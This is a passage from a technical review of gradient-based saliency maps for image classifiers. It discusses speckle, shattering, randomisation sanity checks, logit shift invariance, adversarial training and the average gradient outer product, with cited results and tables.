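In a residual network, each layer adds its result to its own input, so a route around the layer is active for every input. The correlation then falls more slowly, as (3/4)^L, and is still about 0.06 after ten layers. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's sums across a batch of inputs, slows the fall much further. Multiplying each layer's result by a factor β as well makes the correlation roughly 1/(β√L), and Balduzzi and colleagues predict a value of 0.7 for a 100-layer network with β = 0.1.

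These results may have little bearing on a trained digit network. Balduzzi and colleagues state that their analysis applies only before training and that shattering should decrease as the network learns. The coin-toss assumption holds on average only with batch normalisation. Without it, the share of units active for both inputs rises with depth, so the formula overestimates the shattering. Most digit experiments also use networks with only two or three hidden layers, for which the formula predicts a correlation of a quarter or an eighth.

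Shattering also differs from speckle in that it is irregularity in one pixel's score from image to image, rather than in the scores from pixel to pixel within one map. A linear model has no shattering, since its gradient is the same for every image, but its map can still be speckled if its weights are. A fully connected network with random first-layer weights has a speckled map at any depth, even if skip connections keep its gradients similar across images.

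Where shattering does occur, each map correctly shows how the network's output responds to changes in the image, but only to changes too small to be of interest. Two images that look the same to a person can have quite different maps, and neither map can be used to predict how the output would change if a whole stroke disappeared.

### Reliance on fine detail

Speckle could also mean that the network responds strongly to small differences between images. Differentiation exaggerates such responses. For example, in the function sin(x) + 0.01·sin(100x), the second term is a ripple one hundredth as high as the first and hard to see on a graph. In the derivative, cos(x) + cos(100x), the ripple is as high as the main wave. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, therefore describe the gradient as a filter that amplifies high frequencies,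 and the averaging in methods such as SmoothGrad as one that suppresses them. In the example above, averaging the derivative over noise in x with standard deviation 0.05 keeps 99.9% of cos(x) and removes almost all of cos(100x).

The waves here run along a pixel's grey value, while speckle runs across the image. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, try to connect the two. They measure speckle by breaking the map down into waves across the image, finding the power S(ω) at each frequency ω, and computing the expected frequency:

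EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

The expected frequency is low for a map that changes gradually and high for a speckled one. The scores are replaced with their ranks before it is computed, so that a few very large scores don't dominate.

Their theorem says that, for images and other data in which neighbouring features are strongly correlated, the high-frequency part of the network's spectrum is proportional to the high-frequency part of its gradient map's spectrum, so sharp changes in the function lead to fine-grained maps. The proof replaces the network with a kernel model, which makes predictions from the similarity between the new image and the training images. For ReLU networks, this similarity has a sharp peak, like e^(−|Δ|), where Δ is the difference in grey value between the two images. Along a row of pixels, one image may go from darker than the other to brighter. Where their grey values are equal,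 the derivative of e^(−|Δ|) jumps from 1 to −1, whereas the derivative of a rounded peak, such as e^(−Δ²), passes smoothly through zero.

This step is doubtful for fully connected networks. The proof compares the images one position at a time, but the usual kernels for these networks depend on each image as a whole. If the similarity is e^(−D), where *D* is the overall distance between the two images, its gradient is proportional to the difference between them and has no jump where their values cross. The proof also assumes that brightness changes gradually across the image, which Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge rules out sharp edges.

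Their experiments are better evidence. They trained convolutional networks that differed only in the activation function, replacing ReLU with

(1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx))

which has a rounded corner where ReLU has a sharp one and approaches ReLU as β grows. To compare networks of similar quality, they stopped training at a fixed validation accuracy, such as 80% on images of clothes and 60% on a set of larger photographs called Imagenette. Across four settings with ten random starts each, the expected frequency rose on average with β, so sharper corners went with more speckled maps. When they instead trained for about 200 passes without the accuracy limit, the pattern was similar but less clear, and the smoother networks were less accurate. Some of the fine detail that ReLU networks pick up is therefore useful.

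If the speckle reflects what the network does, then a method that smooths the map is in effect explaining a smoother substitute function. Mehrpanah and colleagues call this mismatch the explanation gap and define it as the squared distance between the two functions' gradients, summed over the data. They estimate the gap by how much the method changes the expected frequency of the plain gradient, because most methods don't define their substitute function explicitly. The table gives their results for a convolutional network on Imagenette, multiplied by 10,000.

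| Method | Expected frequency, ReLU | Estimated gap, ReLU | Expected frequency, smooth activation (β = 0.9) | Estimated gap, smooth activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.002 |

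The smoothed network's plain gradient was cleaner than the SmoothGrad map of the ReLU network, and applying SmoothGrad to the smoothed network removed almost no further noise. This supports the claim that the sharp corners of ReLU cause much of the speckle in the maps of ReLU networks. However, smoothing changes the network, as adversarial training does, so the cleaner map describes a different network from the original.

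The estimated gap is a poor measure of faithfulness. Expected frequency measures how grainy a map is, not where its bright pixels are, so shifting a map a few pixels to the left creates no gap. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider this an advantage, but it means that a map with a small gap may still mark the wrong pixels, although a large gap does show that the method has changed the map. Integrated gradients has a gap near zero here, even though its scores can be far from the gradient in a network with saturation.

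None of these tests used a fully connected network. Besides plain convolutional networks, Mehrpanah and colleagues tested ResNet50, a deep residual network, and ViT-B16, a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. In the transformer, ReLU gave a slightly lower expected frequency (0.239) than GELU, a smoother activation function (0.248), which is the opposite of the theory's prediction.

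The results may only partly carry over to fully connected networks, because convolutional networks have far fewer untrained weights. A convolutional filter applies the same weights across the whole image, so training changes them even if the corners of every image are black. In a fully connected network, smoothing ReLU would not remove the term W₁(0)ᵀv, so the unused pixels would still get random scores.

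### Irrelevant features that pass through

Kim and colleagues argue in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) that a noisy map need not accurately show what the network relies on. They propose that the noise arises because the forward pass fails to filter out irrelevant features. If a patch of background makes a unit's sum positive, ReLU passes that sum on, and the backward pass can return a nonzero gradient to the patch.

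Kim and colleagues tested whether a map can mark something useless by replacing the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10 by 10 square of random pixels. Because the square was identical in every image, it could not help to tell the classes apart. A convolutional network reached 73.1% accuracy on these images, compared with 74.6% without the square. Its gradient maps still marked the square, and Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be untruthful.

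The conclusion holds if the map is supposed to show where the evidence is, but not if it is supposed to show sensitivity. Because the square never changed, training never penalized the network for responding to changes in it, and the logit may well respond to them. In such an experiment with a fully connected network, every training image contains the same square, so in the corner the second term of the map's formula, Σₙcₙxₙ, is a multiple of that square. The map would show a copy of the square, probably a faint one, under the speckle left by the random initial weights.

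Kim and colleagues also switched off a network's intermediate activations in random order, either those on the object or those on the background, for 100 correctly classified images. They recorded the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest. Switching off the object's activations reduced this gap more. But when they inspected the activations, the network seemed to keep background features about as often as object features. This second observation is central to the hypothesis, but they made it by eye and left measuring it to later work.

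The hypothesis has to be restated for fully connected networks, because each first-layer unit depends on all 784 pixels. In a convolutional network, each unit in the early layers depends on a small part of the image, so a patch of background gets a zero gradient if all the early units that depend on it are inactive. In a fully connected network, if the pen stroke activates a first-layer unit, the backward pass sends a gradient through that unit to every pixel, including those in the margin and corners. A pixel is filtered out only if its weights are small or their effects cancel, and standard training without weight decay produces neither result for an unused pixel.

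Kim and colleagues propose a remedy, RectGrad, that filters during the backward pass instead. At each ReLU, it multiplies the unit's activation by the gradient reaching it, and passes the gradient on only if the product exceeds a threshold. They usually set the threshold at the layer's 98th percentile, so only the top 2% of units pass anything on. At the input, RectGrad multiplies the gradient by the pixel values and discards negative results.

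In one of their examples, four units with activations 3, 2, 1 and 0 feed an output with weights 1, 10, −100 and 1,000. The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only the top unit may pass the gradient on, RectGrad picks the second, because it adds most to the output. The third unit has a larger effect, but a negative one, so RectGrad blocks its gradient. With a threshold of zero, the method reduces to guided backpropagation multiplied by the input.

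In tests on convolutional networks, a version of RectGrad put the least weight on the random square, closely followed by DeepLIFT. RectGrad also did best when networks were retrained on only the highest-ranked pixels, scoring 0.338 against 0.393 for DeepLIFT and 0.444 for a random ranking, where lower is better. In the remove-and-retrain test, it barely beat gradient times input (0.539 against 0.541). A method that discards 98% of the units in each layer will produce a sparse map whatever caused the speckle, so the clean maps are no evidence for the filtering hypothesis.

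### Evidence that separates the explanations

In Shah and colleagues' control experiment, the null block was always in the lower half. If black was coded as zero, the weights for the black parts of that block kept their starting values throughout training. The fully connected network's gradient map was still nearly empty there, so the speckle from untrained weights in that network must have been faint compared with the scores on the digit. Such speckle can still dominate the corners of a map whose colours are stretched to make faint scores visible.

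Their comparison of gradients before and after training is less decisive on this point. The leftover term, W₁(0)ᵀv, contains the signal *v* from the later layers, and training changes *v* completely. A pixel's gradient can therefore become much larger than the original and unrelated to it, even if the pixel's own weights never change.

Several explanations are consistent with the clean maps seen after adversarial training. This training slightly alters every pixel, including those that are black in all the original images, so it changes weights that standard training leaves unchanged. It also discourages reliance on fine detail, which small changes to the input could disrupt.

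Most of the evidence from trained networks is against shattering being a major cause of speckle. If it were, deeper networks should have noisier maps, and skip connections should make maps cleaner. In their convolutional networks, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that depth had little effect, while skip connections slightly increased the high frequencies and batch normalisation increased them considerably. They note that the result for skip connections still needs to be reconciled with the findings of Balduzzi and colleagues.

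When a shallow fully connected network reads digits, the dots in its maps therefore most likely come from both its random starting weights and what it learned. The dots in the far corners come from the starting weights. Training does change the weights on pixels on and around the strokes, so many of the dots there probably reflect what the network learned, including details too fine for a person to notice. But the starting weights add noise there too, because neighbouring pixels are so similar that the data barely determine how the network should divide the weight between them.

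A direct test would take little computation. Anyone who saves the starting weights of a network trained by plain gradient descent can compute W₁(0)ᵀv for an image and subtract it from the map. Any speckle that remains comes from the weighted sum of training images, so the network learned it. SmoothGrad can't separate the two, because all its noisy copies of the image pass through the same starting weights. Averaging the maps of many networks trained from different random starts would cancel most of the starting-weight term, but it would also remove real differences between the networks, and even convolutional networks differ from one training run to the next.

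## Whether a clear map is a faithful one

The speckle in the corners of a digit map correctly shows how the logit would respond to a mark there, even though it looks like a mistake. A crisp map can be unfaithful, because it might look much the same whatever the network had learned. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces crisp pictures without using a network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared such pictures with importance maps and found that the maps from some methods were strikingly similar to them.

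### Randomising what the network has learned

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that destroy what a network has learned and check whether its maps change. In the weight test, they replaced trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. If a map barely changes in one of these tests, it can't explain what the test destroyed.

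One of their networks was a fully connected digit classifier with 98.7% accuracy. The figure captions say it has three hidden layers, but the appendix lists layers of 2,500, 1,500 and 10 units, which makes two hidden layers and an output layer. To compare two maps of the same digit, Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels in each map by score and computed the correlation between the rankings. They did this once with signed scores and once with absolute values.

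The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, the altered backward pass that also discards negative values at each ReLU, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Its maps looked different when the network was trained on shuffled labels, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the rank correlation for signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random. But maps of absolute values stayed similar to the originals, and a viewer could still make out the object in them.

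### Why the digit appears whatever the weights are

When black is coded as zero, gradient times input can colour only the pen strokes, as can integrated gradients with a black baseline. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of gradients and found that the image's structure still dominated the result, which showed that this effect does not require the network.

Suppose a fifth of the pixels in an image of a digit are not black, and we multiply the image by each of two unrelated random gradients. If we rank the pixels by absolute value, the black pixels tie for last place in both maps, and the stroke pixels take the top places in random order. The rank correlation between the maps is then about 0.98, with tied pixels sharing their average rank. If we keep the signs, it is about zero, because a stroke pixel is as likely to be positive as negative in either map.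 A high rank correlation between absolute values therefore shows almost nothing about a digit classifier, except that both maps are of the same digit.

The signs of the scores carry information about the network. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, drew gradient-times-input maps of a handwritten 3 for several logits of a convolutional network. The 3 was clearly visible in all of them, even the maps for "7" and "5". But the map for "7" tended to give positive scores to pixels that belong in a 7 and negative scores to pixels that don't.

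They used this to build a method that compares each pixel's scores across classes. It keeps a positive score for the predicted class only if no other class gives that pixel a higher score, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. With ten classes and random gradients, only about a fifth of the stroke pixels would keep their scores, so the map nearly disappears when the weights become random, which is enough to pass the weight test. However, the remaining pixels still lie on the strokes, so the image still determines where the colour appears.

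Gradient times input can still be a valid measure of contribution, but the shape of a digit in the map is not evidence that the network recognised the digit.

### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation involves no multiplication by the image, so its clear maps need another explanation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found one by comparing three rules for carrying a gradient back through a ReLU:

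- The plain gradient passes through if the unit is active.
- DeconvNet, the method Zeiler and Fergus used in 2013, passes the gradient on if it is positive, whether or not the unit is active.
- Guided backpropagation requires an active unit and a positive gradient.

In a convolutional network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation provably returns approximately the input image, whichever class the map is meant to explain. The plain gradient returns random noise.

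A unit without a bias is active only if its weighted sum is positive, so its weights resemble the image slightly more than the image's negative. The average of the active units' weights is therefore a faint copy of the image. The plain gradient multiplies each unit's weights by a signal from the layer above, which is negative as often as positive, so the copies cancel. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals, so the copies add up.

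Whether anyone can see the copy depends on how much noise comes with it. In a fully connected network with one hidden layer of *N* units, *d* inputs and normally distributed random weights, the sizes of the copy and the noise have a ratio of about

(1/π) × √(N/d)

Nie and colleagues tried 4,096 hidden units on a colour photograph with 150,528 input values, which makes the ratio about 0.05, and saw only noise in the map. They also shrank the photograph to 12,288 values and used 70,000 units, which raises the ratio to about 0.76. The map improved but was still worse than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

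The difference comes from local connections. Each of those filters covered only 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 values, so a modest number of filters can copy each patch, and the patches together make up the image. In a fully connected network, each unit would have to help copy the whole image at once.

A digit, however, has only 784 pixels. With 2,500 units, the formula gives a ratio of 0.57, so the digit should show faintly through the noise even if the weights are random. This may explain how guided backpropagation could fail the weight test on a fully connected digit network but produce noise for one that receives a large photograph.

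Nie and colleagues describe the guided backpropagation map of a trained convolutional network as a partial recovery of the image. The filters remove some patches, such as those without edges, and the remaining patches form the map. When the researchers slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that a trained network classified it as a "busby", the plain gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. They conclude that guided backpropagation is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. For trained networks this goes too far, since the network learned the filters that select the patches. But a map that stays the same when the predicted class changes can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

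### Criticism of the randomisation tests

Noisy maps can score well on these tests even if they reveal nothing about the network. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) examines SSIM, a similarity measure that Adebayo and colleagues used for photographs. It proves that, under mild assumptions, the expected similarity is lowest for maps that are uncorrelated with each other. A program that ignored the network and drew new random noise each time would therefore get an excellent score. The same is true of the rank correlations used for digits, because two unrelated noise maps have a correlation near zero. The plain gradient may therefore do well on these tests partly because its maps are noisy.

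Binder and colleagues also object to randomising only the top layers, because the lower layers keep their trained weights. If those lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the network can't respond to it either, whatever the weights above. A faithful map should then score the pixel near zero both before and after the randomisation, so the test unfairly penalises the method for the similarity between the two maps.

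A weaker form of this argument holds for fully connected networks. If the first layer is trained and the layers above it are random, a pixel's score is a sum of its first-layer weights multiplied by random numbers. The score's sign is random, but its typical size is proportional to the Euclidean norm of the pixel's weights to active units. Pixels with large trained weights therefore still tend to get large absolute scores, as they should. The argument no longer applies once the first layer is random too.

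Other tests rank the methods differently. Binder and colleagues replaced patches of photographs with blurred copies, in the order given by each map, and recorded how the predicted probabilities changed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This is less surprising than they suggest, because a blurred patch is a large change, which a derivative does not describe well, and a map that only outlines the object will often mark the patches that most affect the prediction.

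*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results also depend on the task. If each image contains one object, a map that outlines the object looks right for almost any network. Its experiments therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and compared one network trained to classify the digit with another trained to classify the shape. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network, so this evidence gives no reason to prefer either method.

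A randomisation test does not settle whether a map is faithful. If a signed map stays the same after every weight has been randomised, that is strong evidence against the method. A change in the map shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. Adebayo and colleagues describe the tests as a way to rule out methods for certain tasks.

### One function, two codings, two maps

The opposite test keeps what the network does the same and checks whether the map stays the same too. Kindermans and colleagues did this with their three-layer digit network. After training it on pixels coded from 0 to 1, they made a second network for pixels coded from −1 to 0. The second network has the same weights, but each first-layer unit's bias changes from *b* to

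b − w·m

where *m* is the shift added to every image, here −1 at each pixel. The new bias cancels the shift exactly, so every unit has the same activation as before and the two networks give the same output for every picture.

In a two-pixel example, the first coding represents an image with one white pixel and one black pixel as (1, 0), and the first network computes x₁ + 2x₂, which gives 1. The second coding represents the same image as (0, −1), and the second network computes x₁ + 2x₂ + 3, which also gives 1. Both networks have the gradient (1, 2), but gradient times input gives (1, 0) for the first and (0, −2) for the second, so the only nonzero attribution moves from the white pixel to the black one.

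In the experiment, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks. Gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different maps. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gave identical maps, because the value for black shifted from 0 to −1 along with the images.

Kindermans and colleagues then chose shifts that broke this method too. When they added a checkerboard to every image and corrected the biases, the checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients maps. They even made a hand-drawn cat appear as the explanation of a digit. For one image *x*, they worked backwards from the map *s* they wanted, dividing pixel by pixel:

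m = s / ∇f(x) − x

Multiplying the gradient by x + m then gives *s*. The shift was limited to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline. PatternAttribution, whose reference point depends on how the features vary together in the data, was unaffected.

The experiment shows that a clean, recognisable picture can come entirely from preprocessing. This is less damaging to integrated gradients than it looks, because shifting the baseline by the same *m* as the images keeps the difference between input and baseline, and therefore all the scores, the same. With the checkerboard, the shifted baseline is the checkerboard itself, so a uniformly black image is no longer an equivalent starting point. Gradient times input can't be corrected this way, because its baseline is always zero.

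The gradient map is noisy, but it is reliable in this test and needs no special care to pass. If two networks give the same output for every picture, the chain rule guarantees that their gradients are also the same, even if their weights differ.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Even the plain gradient depends on which output one differentiates. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add an arbitrary function g(x) to all of a classifier's logits. In the softmax, the common factor cancels:

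exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Every probability stays the same, and so does the loss. But the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g, which can be anything.

In a two-class classifier with logits 2x₁ and 0, the gradient of the first logit is (2, 0). If we add 5x₂ to both logits, that gradient becomes (2, 5) and the map ranks x₂ first, although x₂ still has no effect on any probability. A 2023 paper, *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, shows how someone could modify a convolutional network to exploit this kind of weakness.

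Nobody has to tamper with a network for it to contain such a function. For one training image, gradient descent changes the weights from the last hidden layer *h* to the logit of class *i* by

−(learning rate) × (pᵢ − yᵢ) × h

where pᵢ is the predicted probability and yᵢ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The probabilities add up to 1, and so do the yᵢ, so the changes for the ten digits add up to zero. Without weight decay, plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average of the ten lists of weights, which keeps its random starting value. The average logit depends on this leftover list, and its gradient forms part of the map for every digit. Subtracting the average logit from all ten logits would change the maps but none of the predictions.

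Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own. The gradient measures exactly how sensitive the logit is to the input, but most people want to know about the prediction, which depends only on differences between logits. The gradient of the difference between two logits shows what would make the network favour, for example, a 7 over a 1. Adding the same function to every logit doesn't change this gradient. It doesn't change the gradient of the class probability either, which Baehrens and colleagues used in 2009, but that gradient becomes tiny when the network is nearly certain.

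The same caution applies to tests that delete pixels and measure the change in a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

Their argument implies that logit gradients could be arbitrary, yet these gradients often look structured, at least in convolutional networks. To explain this, they propose that a classifier contains an implicit model of what the images in each class look like. If we treat exp(fᵢ) as proportional to the probability of an image under class *i*, the logit's gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of that class. The better this implicit model matches the real images, the more recognisable the gradient should be to a person.

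To test this, they trained an 18-layer convolutional network on small photographs with an extra term in the loss that improves the match. The gradients became more structured and did better in their tests of explanations, but accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%. Worsening the match made the gradients less structured and their test results worse. If they are right, a readable gradient map of a 7 may show what the network has learned about how 7s look, including features it doesn't use to tell a 7 from a 1.

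### Should fully connected networks give readable maps?

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, take almost the opposite view of noisy maps, proposing as a sanity check that a good method should give readable maps even for a fully connected network. They sensibly distrust a method that gives readable maps only for networks with local connections, because Nie and colleagues showed that such connections can make a map look good whatever the network has learned.

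On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 units, the seven existing methods tested gave mostly noisy maps. The paper's own method, MIP-IN, gave clean maps, with positive scores on the digit, negative scores just around it and scores near zero in the rest of the background.

MIP-IN works backwards through the network, one layer at a time:

1. It starts from the logit of one class, computed for 50,000 training images.
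2. It fits a linear regression that reconstructs the activations of the layer below from this signal, and uses the reconstruction as the signal for the next step down.
3. For the image being explained, it sets the signal to zero at every unit that is inactive for that image.
4. At the input, it multiplies the regression weights of all the layers together to get one score per pixel.

Deng and colleagues fed the reconstructed images back into the network to check that the images kept the relevant information. The logits differed from the originals by 10.1% on average.

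The regression explains why the maps are clean. If the model is linear and has one output, the regression weight for a pixel is the pixel's covariance with the output divided by the output's variance. This is the pattern correction of Haufe and colleagues, so MIP-IN comes closer to measuring how a pixel varies with the output than how sensitive the output is to the pixel. In a deeper network, each regression onto the pixels still produces a weighted sum of the training images, with their average subtracted from each. A pixel that is black in every training image therefore scores zero, and neighbouring pixels tend to get similar scores because their values are similar.

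Deng and colleagues take the empty background as a sign that the map is right, since constant pixels have no statistical association with the output. But the logit of an ordinary trained network is sensitive to those pixels, and a map that leaves them blank does not show this. The regressions would probably also give smooth maps for a network with random weights, because they would still be combining training images. Deng and colleagues do not report testing this, although they cite Adebayo and colleagues as a reason to distrust other methods.

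Their demand is therefore a useful test of whether a method relies on local connections to produce clear pictures, but it can't test faithfulness, because it rests on the assumption that the network recognizes digits roughly as people do. If a fully connected network classified digits by scattered pixels, a faithful map would look scattered, and only an unfaithful one could pass the test.

### Readable maps from adversarial training

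Adversarial training changes the network instead of the attribution method, and it often makes the plain gradient readable. In Shah and colleagues' DiffROAR test, adversarial training also made the gradient better at ranking the informative pixels.

A linear classifier shows one reason. Suppose an adversary may change each pixel by up to ε. The worst change lowers the score of the right class by

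ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

Adversarial training penalizes every weight, including those of unused pixels, so it pushes them towards zero unless they help enough to outweigh the penalty. This should give a sparse map with clean corners.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, cite further explanations. Etmann and colleagues (2019) linked robustness to gradients that align with the image, and Zhang and Zhu (2019) found that robust convolutional networks rely more on shape. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that adversarial training improves the implicit model of each class, much as their extra loss term does, but they leave the proof to others. These explanations are compatible, and nobody seems to have measured how much each contributes in a fully connected network.

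Bhusal and colleagues compared standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added smoothing block. The block blurs the activations of an early layer across neighbouring positions, mixes the channels (the outputs of different filters) and adds the result to the original activations. The table shows their results for the plain gradient. Concentration is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the total score. Instability measures how much the map changes relative to the logits when the input changes slightly, so lower is better. ROAD is the pixel-removal test described earlier, and higher scores are better.

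| Images | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Concentration | Instability | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | Standard | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Clothes | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Clothes | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| Small photographs | Standard | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| Small photographs | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
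| Small photographs | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Larger photographs | Standard | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| Larger photographs | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Larger photographs | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training concentrated the scores but made the maps less stable by this measure. Smoothing recovered some stability, though never quite to the level of standard training. The measure is somewhat biased against robust networks because their logits change less, which makes the ratio larger even if the map changes by the same amount. When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images and compared the maps before and after, the adversarially trained networks were more stable than the standard ones, and smoothing helped further.

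They also showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without revealing which network each map came from. The students rated their trust in the model's classification from 1 to 5, giving averages of 2.02 for standard training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. The maps came from the clothes and the small photographs, where adversarial training had barely changed the ROAD scores and had lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about ten points. The students thus put more trust in the less accurate networks. Concern about attacks could justify that choice, but the students had no information about attacks from the maps.

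All these networks were convolutional. The smoothing block has no direct equivalent in a fully connected network, whose hidden units have no neighbours on an image grid. But adversarial training works on fully connected networks, and it made Shah and colleagues' maps of digits much cleaner.

But the cleaner map describes the retrained network, not the original. SmoothGrad explains a smoothed version of the original network (the explanation gap of the previous section), while adversarial training replaces that network with a new one. If a hospital adopts the adversarially trained classifier and accepts its lower accuracy, the map describes the classifier it uses. The map may be misleading if the hospital keeps the standard classifier, because the two networks can classify a scan the same way and still respond differently when the scan changes.

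## Importance averaged over a whole dataset

Adversarial training produces cleaner maps by changing the network. Another approach keeps the network unchanged and combines its gradients over many images into a global importance map, with one score per pixel for the whole model. On some tasks, this map shows something recognisable even though the gradients of single images do not.

Simply averaging the gradients won't work, because positive and negative derivatives cancel, as they would for the iris petals of Baehrens and colleagues. A network with two hidden units shows the problem and the remedy:

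f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) = |x₁|

Suppose a network outputs |x₁| and ignores its other input, x₂. The derivative for x₁ is 1 when x₁ is positive and −1 when it is negative. On data symmetric about zero, these derivatives average to 0, the same score as for x₂, although the output depends entirely on x₁. If we square the derivatives before averaging, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

### The average gradient outer product

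The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, contains these squares. For *n* inputs, it is

G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The gradient is a column of *d* numbers, one per feature. Multiplying it by its own transpose gives a *d* by *d* matrix, in which the entry for features *j* and *k* is the product of their derivatives. On the diagonal, *j* and *k* are the same feature, so

Gⱼⱼ = (1/n) Σ (∂f/∂xⱼ)²

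Each diagonal entry of G is one feature's mean squared gradient. For networks with several outputs, *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) also sums the squares over the outputs. The off-diagonal entries show whether the output's derivatives with respect to two features tend to have the same sign. For any direction *z* of length 1, zᵀGz is the average squared rate at which the output changes along *z*. The eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction in which small changes to the input affect the output most on average.

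Squaring stops derivatives of opposite sign from cancelling, including those that are only noise. A pixel that is black in every image keeps its random first-layer weights, so its mean squared derivative is above zero. Averaging can still make the scores of such pixels more even, because the signals *v* from the later layers differ between images and each image therefore gives a different mixture of the same random weights. If the signals are spread evenly over 50 directions, these scores vary by about 20% around their common mean, compared with about 140% for the squared gradient of one image. The speckle then fades into an even grey, and the pixels that matter can stand out. If *v* has the same direction for every image, averaging doesn't reduce the speckle at all.

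### A match with the first-layer weights

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) compared G with W₁ᵀW₁, a matrix that requires no gradients. Its diagonal entry for a pixel is the sum of the squared weights from that pixel to the first layer. In the network for |x₁|, the weights from x₁ are 1 and −1 and those from x₂ are 0, so the diagonal entries are 2 and 0, which are proportional to those of G.

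They trained fully connected networks on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs. The correlations between the two matrices were 0.993 for detecting stubble, 0.970 for neckties, 0.998 for smiles and 0.991 for rosy cheeks. The leading eigenvectors of the two matrices also looked the same when drawn as images.

In a network with two hidden layers trained to detect glasses, the bright pixels in an image of the diagonal of W₁ᵀW₁ formed a pattern corresponding to glasses. A second network, whose first layer kept its random weights, fitted the training images equally well but made considerably more errors on new ones. Its W₁ᵀW₁ showed no glasses because its first layer was never trained. A map of this kind needs the feature to appear in roughly the same place in every image, as glasses do in these 96-by-96-pixel portraits. Handwritten strokes vary in position, so the corresponding map for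 MNIST would probably show a blurred region in the middle of the image rather than a recognizable digit.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular tasks and found a median correlation above 0.85. They started the first-layer weights near zero and subtracted the starting weights before computing WᵀW for each layer. Both steps reduce the random term that causes speckle in the corners of digit maps, so the correlation may be lower in a network with ordinary starting weights.

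The preprint says that the two matrices are proportional, a claim called the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer). The published version, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*, appeared in *Science*. As Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) restate it in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, its relation includes an exponent:

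W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ G^α, with α = 1/2 as the proposed value

*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) also uses 1/2, and notes that the match is typically close but not exact.

A linear network with two layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x, shows where the exponent comes from. If W₂ᵀW₂ equals W₁W₁ᵀ at the start, gradient descent in very small steps keeps them equal. The gradient matrix is then

G = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

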